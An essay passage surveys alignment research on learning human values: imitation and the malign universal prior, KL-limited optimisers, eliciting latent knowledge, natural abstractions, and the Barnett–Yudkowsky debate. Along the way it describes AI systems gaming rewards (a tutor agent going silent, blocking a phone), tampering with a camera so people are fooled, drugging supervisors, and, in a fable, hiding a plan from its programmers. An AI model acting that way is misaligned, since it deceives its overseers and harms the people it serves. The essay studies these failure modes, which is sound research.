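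Christiano's essay is mainly about a different difficulty, which is that a machine that can't copy someone exactly may copy the wrong things. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in three seconds, and otherwise knocks them over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. It matches the person on 5% of trials if it always knocks them over, and on none if it always stacks them, because the person never takes ten seconds. Judged by how often it matches the person, and by several other common measures, the best copy is a robot that always knocks the blocks over. Engineers could instead reward the robot for achieving what the person intended, but then it would be maximising a score again.

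### Christiano's 2012 proposal

Copying could also supply a goal for an AI that is far more capable than the person it copies. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed defining the AI's utility function, the quantity it tries to maximise, as whatever a particular person would settle on after very long reflection. The definition starts with records of that person's brain or behaviour and takes the simplest model that fits them. It then places this simulated person in a pleasant imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where they can create colleagues and think for as long as they need.

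Nobody would have to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is a precise number even though nobody could count that high. A mathematician can still estimate that about one number in $9 \times 10^{29}$ near that size is prime. Similarly, an AI might work out that the simulated person would almost certainly reject torture, even if it couldn't predict their views on population growth. The proposal also leaves the person to decide which of their past acts were mistakes.

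Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal from the same year, readers worried that the simulated person might go mad from isolation, lose themselves in pleasures or put off the question for ever. Christiano accepted that the situation could change someone's values. For example, a person who realised they existed only in a hypothetical might come to care more about hypothetical people.

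Another reader feared that the AI might seize the world's resources just to compute the answer. Someone replied that an AI clever enough to see the use of taking over the world could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That is reassuring only if the AI can tell roughly what the simulated person would object to before it finishes the computation. The designers would also have to make moral choices that the mathematics doesn't specify, such as whose brain to copy, at what age, and how long to let the person think.

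### Could other minds control the predictions?

The 2012 definition and any imitator based on the universal prior both rely on the simplest model that fits a person. In 2016 Christiano argued that this prior may be *malign*, meaning that some of its explanations contain beings who would distort the predictions for their own ends. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

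One program that predicts the daughter's typing simulates our universe and reads her keystrokes. Another simulates a different universe, where intelligent beings evolve. If they discover that their universe has simple laws, they will realise that a short program computes it, and that this program has some weight in any prediction made with the universal prior. The program has to read its output from somewhere in that universe, such as one location at regular intervals. The beings could work out which locations are simplest to specify and take control of them.

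The beings could then simulate other worlds, including ours, and look for someone who is about to use the prior for an important decision. Until that decision, they would output the daughter's keystrokes correctly, so their program would have a perfect record. Then they would output something else, such as instructions for building an AI with their goals. The plan adds nothing to the program's length, because they think of it themselves.

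Xu estimates that such a universe could be described in roughly 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, take about 4 bytes to describe in the most favourable programming language. He guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life would develop, and that a couple more could specify where to read the output.

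The beings still have to pick out the daughter's keyboard from everything they could simulate. They have an advantage over the direct program because they look only at places where somebody makes important decisions, and most of our universe is empty space. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reduces the dispute roughly to whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe the beings' universe. Earth takes up about one part in $3 \times 10^{59}$ of the observable universe, so specifying it by position alone would take almost 200 bits. Describing the beings' universe would take fewer bits than that if the description fit in 16 bytes (128 bits), but about forty times as many if it needed 1,000 bytes.

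### Replies to the malign prior argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a program wouldn't need the beings, because a shorter program could presumably choose directly from the same collection of important worlds that the beings would choose from. This is the best reply so far, but it assumes that "a place where someone makes an important decision" has a short definition. Nobody has written that definition, and simulating a civilisation from a few bytes might be a shorter way to find such places.

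Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the beings would bother, because the scheme would take a lot of resources and the beings could never check whether it had worked. They add that if this were the simplest explanation of the data, people should believe it about their own lives too. Wyeth used to find a similar argument convincing but changed his mind, partly because people know that whatever is making predictions must be somewhere in the universe, and Solomonoff induction doesn't include that assumption. A person therefore isn't surprised to find herself on an inhabited planet rather than inside a star. The universal prior treats the keyboard's location as an unexplained coincidence, so it assigns a higher probability to a hypothesis that explains it.

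In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist also doubted that beings inside a program could understand the predictor well enough to control it, as the argument requires, when the predictor has enough computing power to run them and everything else. One reply in the same discussion was that methods for solving the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so a slow predictor could contain a much faster one.

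Each important decision that passes without interference also makes the beings less likely to exist. Wyeth expects this evidence to accumulate slowly, so the worry could last for many years. He also notes that the argument works only if the beings' universe is simple, produces life fairly early, and has computing power to spare, and if its inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other universes. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

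Giving less weight to slow programs might help, since simulating a universe takes a long time. A reviewer of Xu's essay thought the problem would remain for any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, frames them in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which universes are likely to contain simulations.

The argument shows that a predictor with a perfect record can still be wrong when it matters most. Solomonoff's bound allows a limited number of errors, and one could be enough. As Xu points out, this is a good reason not to let the universal prior define a utility function for the whole future. The argument is much weaker as a prediction about AI systems that engineers could build, because it depends on guesses about the size and motives of civilisations nobody has observed. The replies make it plausible, but don't prove, that the beings would have little weight.

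### When an optimiser exploits the copy's uncertainty

An explanation with a weight of one in a million hardly affects an AI that only copies, because the AI would act on it about once in a million opportunities. It matters more if engineers try to improve on human performance by having an agent maximise a reward while staying close to a copy of a trusted person. Companies train language models in roughly this way. The usual measure of closeness is the *KL divergence* between the agent's policy $\pi$ and the copy $\beta$:

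$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the agent always takes an action that the copy would take one time in a thousand, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. If the copy would never take that action, the divergence is infinite, so any limit on divergence rules the action out.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that an ideal Bayesian copy is certain of too little for this to work. Take any program that predicts the daughter well. Now add an instruction: the first time some event $E$ happens, stop acting like her and maximise the reward. If $E$ has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, so no amount of past data favours the normal one. The second program is longer by only

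$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

bits. Here $K(U)$ is the length of a description of the reward, $K(E)$ the length of a description of the event, and $d$ a small constant. The remaining term describes the product of $v$, the amount of reward the agent is aiming for, and $\xi$, the probability the copy gave to the history so far.

If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the copy gives the reward-maximising behaviour at least about a millionth of the weight it gives to normal behaviour. An agent that switches to that behaviour therefore diverges from the copy by at most about 14 ($20 \ln 2$) in total, however long it continues. If the reward is a count of days without a complaint, the agent might wait for the first power cut on a Sunday and then block the mother's phone, which the daughter would never do. Collecting more data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the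 simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral, a language model that predicts text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral played the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent could diverge from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher by a total of at most 10 or 20 per conversation.

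With a divergence limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the scoring program rated as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences accounted for much of the permitted divergence. After them, Mixtral gave silence a higher probability, so each further silence added almost nothing to the total. With a limit of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the copy would show in about one in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that real teachers were silent even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the unmodified model's teaching above that of the agent with a limit of 20 in 89% of cases.

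The experiment shows an optimiser using a simple behaviour that the copy hadn't ruled out. But the theorem is alarming only if the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple, which the experiment doesn't test. The teacher's silence is also a mild failure. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader suggested also checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal. That might have caught the silence, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

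### Is plain imitation safe?

Cohen and Hutter, who also worked on the 2024 paper, think that an advanced AI that only imitates people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation. They reject the suggestion that an imitator might learn to pursue goals optimally because "achieve this goal" is simpler than "achieve it as a human would". They argue that people's behaviour often shows that they don't plan optimally, and that a program that acted like a human in most situations but optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated.

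That program closely resembles the one in the 2024 proof, but the two papers are consistent. The extra complication gives the program a low weight, which protects an AI that picks actions in proportion to their probability, but not one that uses an optimiser to search for actions with a high reward and a tolerable probability.

Critics of the safety argument reply that nobody has ever been able to take total control, so there is no evidence about what people would do with the opportunity. This seems a minor worry for a single copy working at human speed, because the copy would have no more power than the person. It is more serious for a million fast copies of one person, because no human has experienced that situation and so the training data don't cover it.

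### Copies that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend a more cautious copy, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022. It keeps a set of leading explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one explanation gives the daughter a 90% chance of calling an ambulance and a 10% chance of waiting, and another gives 70% and 30%. The copy calls 70% of the time, waits 10% of the time, and asks her what to do the remaining 20% of the time. If the correct explanation is in the set, the copy never overestimates how likely she is to do something. An agent that stays close to this copy is therefore at least as close to the daughter as it is to the copy.

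The copy needs to ask less often as it learns, but no computer can run the exact method. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would trust where a mistake could be catastrophic.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines reward-seeking with human help in a different way. Its agent is a version of AIXI that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a very large penalty, such as −1,000, possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. If even its best plan has a 0.3% chance of a lasting penalty, that plan's expected value is about 0.997 − 3, or −2. A trusted mentor takes over whenever this value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

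Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that its own reward-seeking never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. This second result would rule out blocking the mother's phone, if that counts as simple enough and no mentor has done it. It would also rule out a harmless new treatment that is equally simple to describe, until a mentor tries it.

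## Can human values be located inside a world model?

An AI that copies a person inherits that person's limits. To do better, it needs a goal. A world model that predicts people well may already represent what they value, among many other things, but engineers who want to use those values as that goal still have to specify which part of the model represents them.

The number of bits this takes is the *conditional complexity* of human values, $K(V \mid W)$. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the values $V$ when it can consult the world model $W$ for free. Nobody could squeeze a novel into twenty characters, but a twenty-character shelf mark is enough to find it in a library that owns a copy. In the same way,

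$$K(V) \;\le\; K(W) + K(V \mid W) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. $K(V)$ could run to billions of bits while $K(V \mid W)$ is tiny, because training the AI to predict has already supplied $W$. Optimists expect this to happen. Engineers often teach a machine something they can't define by training it on a broader task that includes it, then narrowing it down with examples.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, accepts part of this argument. He reasons that whatever complexity human values have must already be inside human brains, since people can't even talk about something their brains don't point to. So a rule that takes in a description of the universe, including people, and returns what they value might be short. But nobody had written one down, even for a modest goal such as having an AI make one strawberry with molecular nanotechnology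 and then stop, with few side effects.

### Ten labels, or no number of labels

Suppose the world model contains 1,024 candidate concepts, one of which is "good for people". Engineers show the system situations and label each one yes or no. If each situation falls under half of the remaining concepts, each label halves the list, and after ten labels one concept is left. There are about 178 million ways to choose three concepts from the list, but 28 labels that each halve the remaining combinations would identify any one of them.

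Children seem to learn words in a similar way. The alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so the baby must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word.

Now suppose the list also contains "approved by people". Calming a frightened patient is both good and approved of, and stealing from one is neither. If "good" and "approved by people" agree on every labelled case, the engineers can't separate them, however many labels they collect. They need a case where people approve of something bad. For example, the daughter might approve when she sees her mother sitting quietly, not knowing that the AI has sedated her. But if the daughter is labelling the cases, she will label this one "good". People can label it correctly if they later discover the deception, but not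 if they never do.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose the labellers are wrong about one case in 100, in ways that a good model of people can predict. "Approved by people" then fits every label, but "good for people" fits only if the system treats the mistakes as random noise, which takes about 0.08 extra bits per label to encode. After 1,000 labels, "approved by people" has an advantage of about 81 bits, so more labels from the same people make the system more confident in the wrong concept.

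### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center studied this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the factual question of whether a diamond is still in its vault. In their example, an AI guards the diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for sequences whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these sequences let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast that video correctly, so it contains the information people need to tell whether the diamond is still there.

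The researchers therefore want to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases that people can judge, and two different reporters would get all of those cases right. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief has stolen the diamond and fooled the camera perfectly, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

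Christiano and colleagues describe their research method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it would fail. In one round, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to trick the people watching, and then supplies the labels. A reporter that simulates the watchers would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would see through any trick a person could devise, and would still miss tampering that relied on transistor physics unknown to people. In another round, the builder has AI assistants teach people new science first. The breaker replies that training a network may discover useful regularities more efficiently than anyone can explain them, so the predictor could still rely on some that people don't understand.

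*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of this worry and proves it. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the AI's own model. The two coincide for a capable enough AI with enough information, so an AI rewarded for correct answers might learn to give honest ones. But if the graders make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, any AI that performs optimally in training must imitate the graders. And if the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, feedback on behaviour still can't guarantee an honest AI. For example, a program trained to spot faulty code might learn to flag either faulty code or code an engineer would call faulty, which differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

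The theorem shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest AI, but not how likely they are to get one. It assumes that training doesn't favour any optimally performing AI over another, whereas real methods do favour some, perhaps the honest ones. It also doesn't cover methods that involve examining the AI's internals. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may make the problem easier than it really is.

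### When the AI uses different concepts

A daughter thinks about her mother in terms of falls, gardens and loneliness. An AI might model the mother with thousands of variables for gait, hormones and sleep, none of which corresponds to loneliness. Christiano and colleagues call such a difference an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. To use the daughter's values, the AI would need a way to map her concepts onto its own.

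Some mappings between a person's concepts and a predictor's are easy. If a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", and the predictor records what occupies each point in space, a short program can check every point and convert one description into the other. The program gets longer if the predictor works with atoms or fields. An AI might also forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which some of a network's computation has no short explanation.

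This threatens the optimists' hope that $K(V \mid W)$ is small, because a better predictor's concepts aren't necessarily easier to translate. It also weakens an obvious way to favour the direct translator, which is to penalise long programs. A human simulator has to include a model of a person, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the model of a person takes a million bits and the dictionary half a million, the penalty favours the translator. But if a larger predictor needs a dictionary of two million bits, the penalty favours the simulator. This is more likely when the predictor already forecasts people, because the simulator can reuse its model of them.

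Other penalties have weaknesses too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a translator can draw on information that isn't in the video. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary more without being more honest.

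### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth has argued for several years that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If he is right, translating between their concepts should usually be possible. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) sets out his reasoning. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise soon drowns out the effect of a hair. Noise drowns out most other details of the world in the same way. The few facts that affect distant things tend to leave traces in many places. For example, any small patch of a turning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning. Anything that has to predict the world with limited resources should end up tracking such facts.

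Wentworth and Lorell give a precise version. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different hidden variables to explain them. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition is that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The second is that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can work it out from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion by observing another.

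They prove that Alice can always compute her variable $\Lambda$ from Bob's, whichever explanation he uses, exactly when $\Lambda$ is a natural latent. Bob's variable must carry everything the two parts share, which includes a natural latent, so his variable determines $\Lambda$. Conversely, Bob might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his explanation, so $\Lambda$ has to be readable from each of them.

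The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so knowing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that anyone who represents the coin's bias can work out the first majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

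The mother's love of her garden may come close to meeting these conditions, since either of two ordinary summers would reveal it. Her values as a whole are less likely to meet them. If we can't separate her aims from her errors by observing her behaviour, then no period of it reveals her aims alone, so they fail the second condition. Her lunches in either of two years would show that she tends to eat cake, but not why.

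Chan and colleagues found several gaps in the earlier theory. One is that it measures information but doesn't account for how hard that information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it without the key. Similarly, two AIs could share a concept in Wentworth's sense even if nobody could translate it in practice.

The answer can also depend on how you divide the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each particle's position tells you something about the other's. If you instead describe the system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, this shared information can disappear. The 2025 theorem applies to finite systems, which addresses a complaint that earlier results applied only at infinite distance. But it still assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world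 into parts.

No one had also proved that real minds converge on the same concepts, or that natural concepts are separate rather than points on a continuum. A gear has a speed and a temperature, but a mind could in principle track any weighted sum of the two. If "good for people" shades into "approved by people" through countless intermediate concepts, the candidates can't be reduced to a list of 1,024, and a slightly wrong pointer may pick out a concept that looks almost right.

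### The pointers problem

People also care about things they will never observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world there is a genocide in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it, so he ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When a picture does show a news report of mass graves, he ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

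Someone who wants a genocide not to happen wants this whether or not he would hear of it. His values therefore depend on *latent variables*, the things his world model infers from what he sees and hears. Some of these have no counterpart in reality. A widow may want her late husband to be at peace, meaning that his spirit is happy. If there are no spirits, nothing in an AI's accurate world model corresponds to that part of her utility function. If the AI adopts her world model instead, it may make bad predictions. Wentworth calls the task of finding what such variables correspond to in reality, if anything, the pointers problem, and considered it the main conceptual barrier to making AI safe.

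Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth took the name, replied that engineers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching concepts. People already have some idea what to do when something they valued turns out not to exist, and an AI should learn how they would want it to handle such cases. The widow might decide that she cares about her husband's memory, or about keeping a promise to him. Demski seems right about the goal, but the AI would then have to locate her views about changing her mind as well as her values.

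### Do networks and brains form matching concepts?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that the internal representations of neural networks converge on a shared one as the networks become more capable. A network represents each picture or sentence as a point in a space with many dimensions. One way to compare two networks is to take 1,000 items, list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours.

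*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this kind of agreement remained robust in a retest, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and adds that networks agree more about which items are neighbours than about how far apart they are. The same pattern appeared with a more flexible measure of distance, and in representations of video and text. Most work has studied networks that process pictures or language. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that predict the results of actions, the kind an AI would plan with.

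If all good representations converge, those in human brains should converge too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore predicts that language models should match brain activity better if they are larger, if they are trained on more kinds of task, and if they handle images as well as text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) compares people with one another and recovers a shared space from their brain data, without using an artificial network as the standard.

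Older evidence is more mixed. Chan and colleagues cite an early comparison in which some features appeared in one network but not in another. They also cite a study in which repeated training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalised differently.

The recent results make it more likely that an AI will have concepts close to "fall", "garden" and perhaps "lonely", but they are less informative about values. When two networks agree about which concepts are neighbours, they both place "good for people" near "approved by people", and an engineer needs to tell these two concepts apart. Agreement about the distances between concepts would be more useful for that, but networks agree less about distances than about neighbours.

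### Can anyone read the concepts out?

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, directions in the internal activity of language models that track whether a statement is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this as part of its evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. Its own method trains a model with a range of graders, tells it how reliable each one is, and later asks for the answer that an ideal grader would reward. This should help if the model extrapolates from better graders to the truth, but it could instead extrapolate to the judgments of an unusually careful person, who would still believe what the camera shows.

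*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested how well a single question reveals what a model believes. The researchers inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its responses and measured how well that belief predicted its other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. The figure was much lower for weaker models, whose beliefs were also less coherently related to their actions.

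This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get values out of a capable model by asking for its judgement. But the experiment measured beliefs about events, not values, and inferred them from the model's own responses. A model that consistently reported what a person would believe could score just as well, so the result doesn't show whether the responses reflect the model's own beliefs or its prediction of a person's.

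### Finding values in the model and steering by them

Three researchers working under Wentworth proposed in 2022 to skip the questions and extract values directly. Their AI would have a world model, trained only to predict, and a separate planner. One program would search the world model for the computation that represents a particular person, the operator, and work out the operator's policy $\pi$. A second would infer the operator's utility function $U$, and the planner would then maximise it. To score each candidate, they define

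$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 P(\text{a random policy does at least as well as } \pi \text{ by } U)$$

and give $U$ a probability proportional to $2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)} \cdot 2^{-K(U)}$. If one random policy in 1,024 would serve a love of gardens as well as the mother does, $g$ is 10, which makes up for ten bits of complexity in $U$.

The formula handles the strangest explanations of behaviour well. If she wanted nothing, every policy would do equally well and $g$ would be zero. If she wanted the opposite of her real aims, most random policies would beat hers. If she wanted to do exactly what she does, $g$ would be very large, but $U$ would have to contain her whole policy, and with a universal prior over policies the complexity of $U$ would roughly cancel the large $g$. These results depend on the assumption that people are good at getting what they want, so the formula may still count a consistent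 weakness for cake as one of her aims.

Finding the operator is harder. Nobody knows how to list the computations inside a neural network, and a search for intelligent agents might find a chess program or even a thermostat, which have simpler goals than a person does. The researchers tried the formula only on a very small example. One of them later judged that identifying agents in the world model was the main difficulty in carrying out the plan.

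Wentworth's own proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, relies on *interpretability*, the study of what the internal parts of a network represent. Engineers would find the AI's concept of whatever they want it to pursue, find the part that searches for plans, and connect the two. He assumes that the concept exists and that the AI has a general search process that can take a new target. Commenters doubted that the search process would be so general. A chess program is fast partly because of shortcuts that work only for winning, and these would be useless for keeping as many pawns as possible. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises a doubt about the concept, because the AI's concepts of what people care about may be very fuzzy.

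Wentworth expected that engineers would have to build the target by combining the AI's concepts, since they might not find a single concept that matched it. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

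## What do language models show about learning values from text?

The daughter can describe her mother's situation to a chatbot and ask whether a care home would be better, and the chatbot will usually give a sensible answer. Nobody has to search the language model for its concept of goodness first. The chatbot learned to give such answers mostly by predicting text that people wrote, so language models are the nearest thing to a real test of whether a good predictor comes to model human values.

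Training begins with a network that gives a probability to every possible next word. Developers score the probability it gave to the word that came next, using the same logarithmic score that rewards honest forecasts, and adjust the network to reduce its penalty. Suppose a man in a story has read his sister's diary, and the next word is "ashamed". If the network gave this word a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6. If it gave 20%, the penalty is only 1.6. To keep the penalty low over many stories, the network's predictions have to reflect what people are ashamed of.

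Companies then train the network further on people's ratings of its answers. A chatbot's moral judgement therefore shows what an AI can learn by both observing people and asking them, and is weaker evidence of what it can learn by observation alone.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett relied on the fact that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, even when their literal words asked for something else. In a 2017 talk, Soares had retold the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at such a task.

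He suggested that engineers could describe an outcome to a successor to GPT-4, ask how good it is, and use the answers as a value function about as accurate as an average person's judgment. People could read these answers, unlike knowledge that stays inside a world model. The method is also cheap. The experiment in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) cost about $30 for 3,000 calls to five leading models, or about a cent per call.

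If this works, the complexity of human values matters less. Writing them out might take billions of bits, but an instruction to query the model takes one line. Barnett argued that engineers would no longer have to put something complicated into an AI's goals. They would only have to put in a reference to a function they already had. He wasn't claiming that human values are simple, and he accepted that nobody yet knew how to make an AI care about that function.

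### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need good bearings but is impossible for other reasons. He thought the hard part was getting a complicated target into an AI's preferences, and that a device that rated outcomes perfectly would not make the target any simpler. Barnett had granted the point about prediction from the start.

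When the two argued again in 2024, Yudkowsky added that nobody can connect an abstract function directly to an AI, because something physical has to compute it. If a person does this by pressing a button, the AI may find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works better than doing good. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, since judging a plan tends to be easier than producing one and people can use other software to help them judge. Judging is often easier, but in the example of the diamond and the tampered camera, people can't judge the result.

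Yudkowsky also thought that everyday talk about right and wrong was unsuitable material to learn from. He would want a superintelligence to have goals that people don't have themselves, such as accepting correction or having little impact on the world. Another participant pointed out that people do discuss these goals, so they are in the training data. This seems right as far as knowledge of the goals is concerned. For example, Soares's public paper on value learning explains why an AI should accept correction.

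If an AI's goals came out of training by luck, even a goal that took only 100 bits to specify would have about one chance in $10^{30}$ of appearing, so it would hardly matter that human values take far more. Complexity makes a practical difference when engineers can influence an AI's goals but can't set them exactly, and Barnett's one-line instruction is meant to help then. But another participant noted that a good world model shortens the description of every goal, including the bad ones. If "do what the model calls good" takes one line, so does "do whatever earns a high rating". Training might produce either, and GPT-4's good answers don't show which is more likely.

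### Phoning a friend

One critic compared asking GPT-4 what's good to dialing a random number and asking whoever answers. Both are short instructions, but the critic argued that nobody believes the phone call solves part of the problem, that calling a moral philosopher wouldn't either, and that there is no clear reason why asking GPT-4 should be different.

Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone fails for reasons that don't apply to a language model built into the AI. The stranger doesn't know the background and couldn't absorb it even if someone explained it. She is also slower and less intelligent than the AI, so consulting her about every decision would be impractical. A built-in model could use the AI's own representation of a plan and check each step as the AI planned it.

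These advantages over a phone call depend on the model being able to follow the AI's reasoning. A model far less capable than the AI is in much the same position as the stranger. An equally capable model can follow the plan, but engineers then need a reason to trust its ratings of plans they can't evaluate themselves.

### Soares's reply

Soares argued that the hard part of value specification is singling out concepts that still lead to good outcomes when a superintelligence pursues them as far as it can. He was not impressed that a model knows to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. A civilisation of copied human minds might build a wonderful future, but very little of what would let them do so appears in their answers to moral dilemmas.

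Barnett asked whether ordinary people could single out such concepts. Soares said they couldn't do so directly, but sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by defining the target as whatever humanity would want after long reflection. He thought that if such a definition works, specifying values isn't all that hard. He warned against replacing the people in the definition with a language model's picture of them, because small errors in how it represents human reflection could grow into large differences in the result. If each step of a long argument has a 1% chance of being one the real person would have rejected, the chance of getting through 100 steps without such an error is only 37%.

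Barnett also asked Soares to name something that people could do and the next models couldn't. Soares proposed training a model only on text written before about 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the model to come up with an indirect definition on its own. The experiment would test whether a model can work out an idea about values that is missing from its training text, though Soares considered it only loosely related to the main question.

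### What had MIRI's researchers claimed?

Barnett's argument is partly historical, because he assumes that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger once presented value specification as a hard problem in itself.

The older texts show that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand people. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that raw cognitive power doesn't by itself prevent a bad outcome. His 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, includes a fable about an AI whose programmers tell it to produce smiles. When it proposes injecting people with heroin, they add a penalty for administering drugs. It then plans to make people's brains produce their own opiates, but it understands its programmers well enough to predict that they would object, so it hides the plan.

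The texts also support Barnett's claim that MIRI thought specification was hard. Yudkowsky told the fable to explain why alignment is hard, and it begins with programmers writing down the wrong goal. Soares wrote in 2015 that an intelligent system "may already have the data needed, given that the right question is asked", but that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of them was "no easy task". Barnett also cites a 2017 Arbital page, which he takes to be Yudkowsky's, for the claim that a function from a physical description of the universe to its true value would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence.

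Language models have weakened one of MIRI's older arguments. Bensinger considered the idea of telling a simple early AI to become friendly once it was clever enough to understand what that meant. He objected that someone would have to put the instruction into code, and "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". Language models already interpret such instructions, even though they are far from superintelligent. Barnett quotes an admission from MIRI's side that this ability came earlier than expected.

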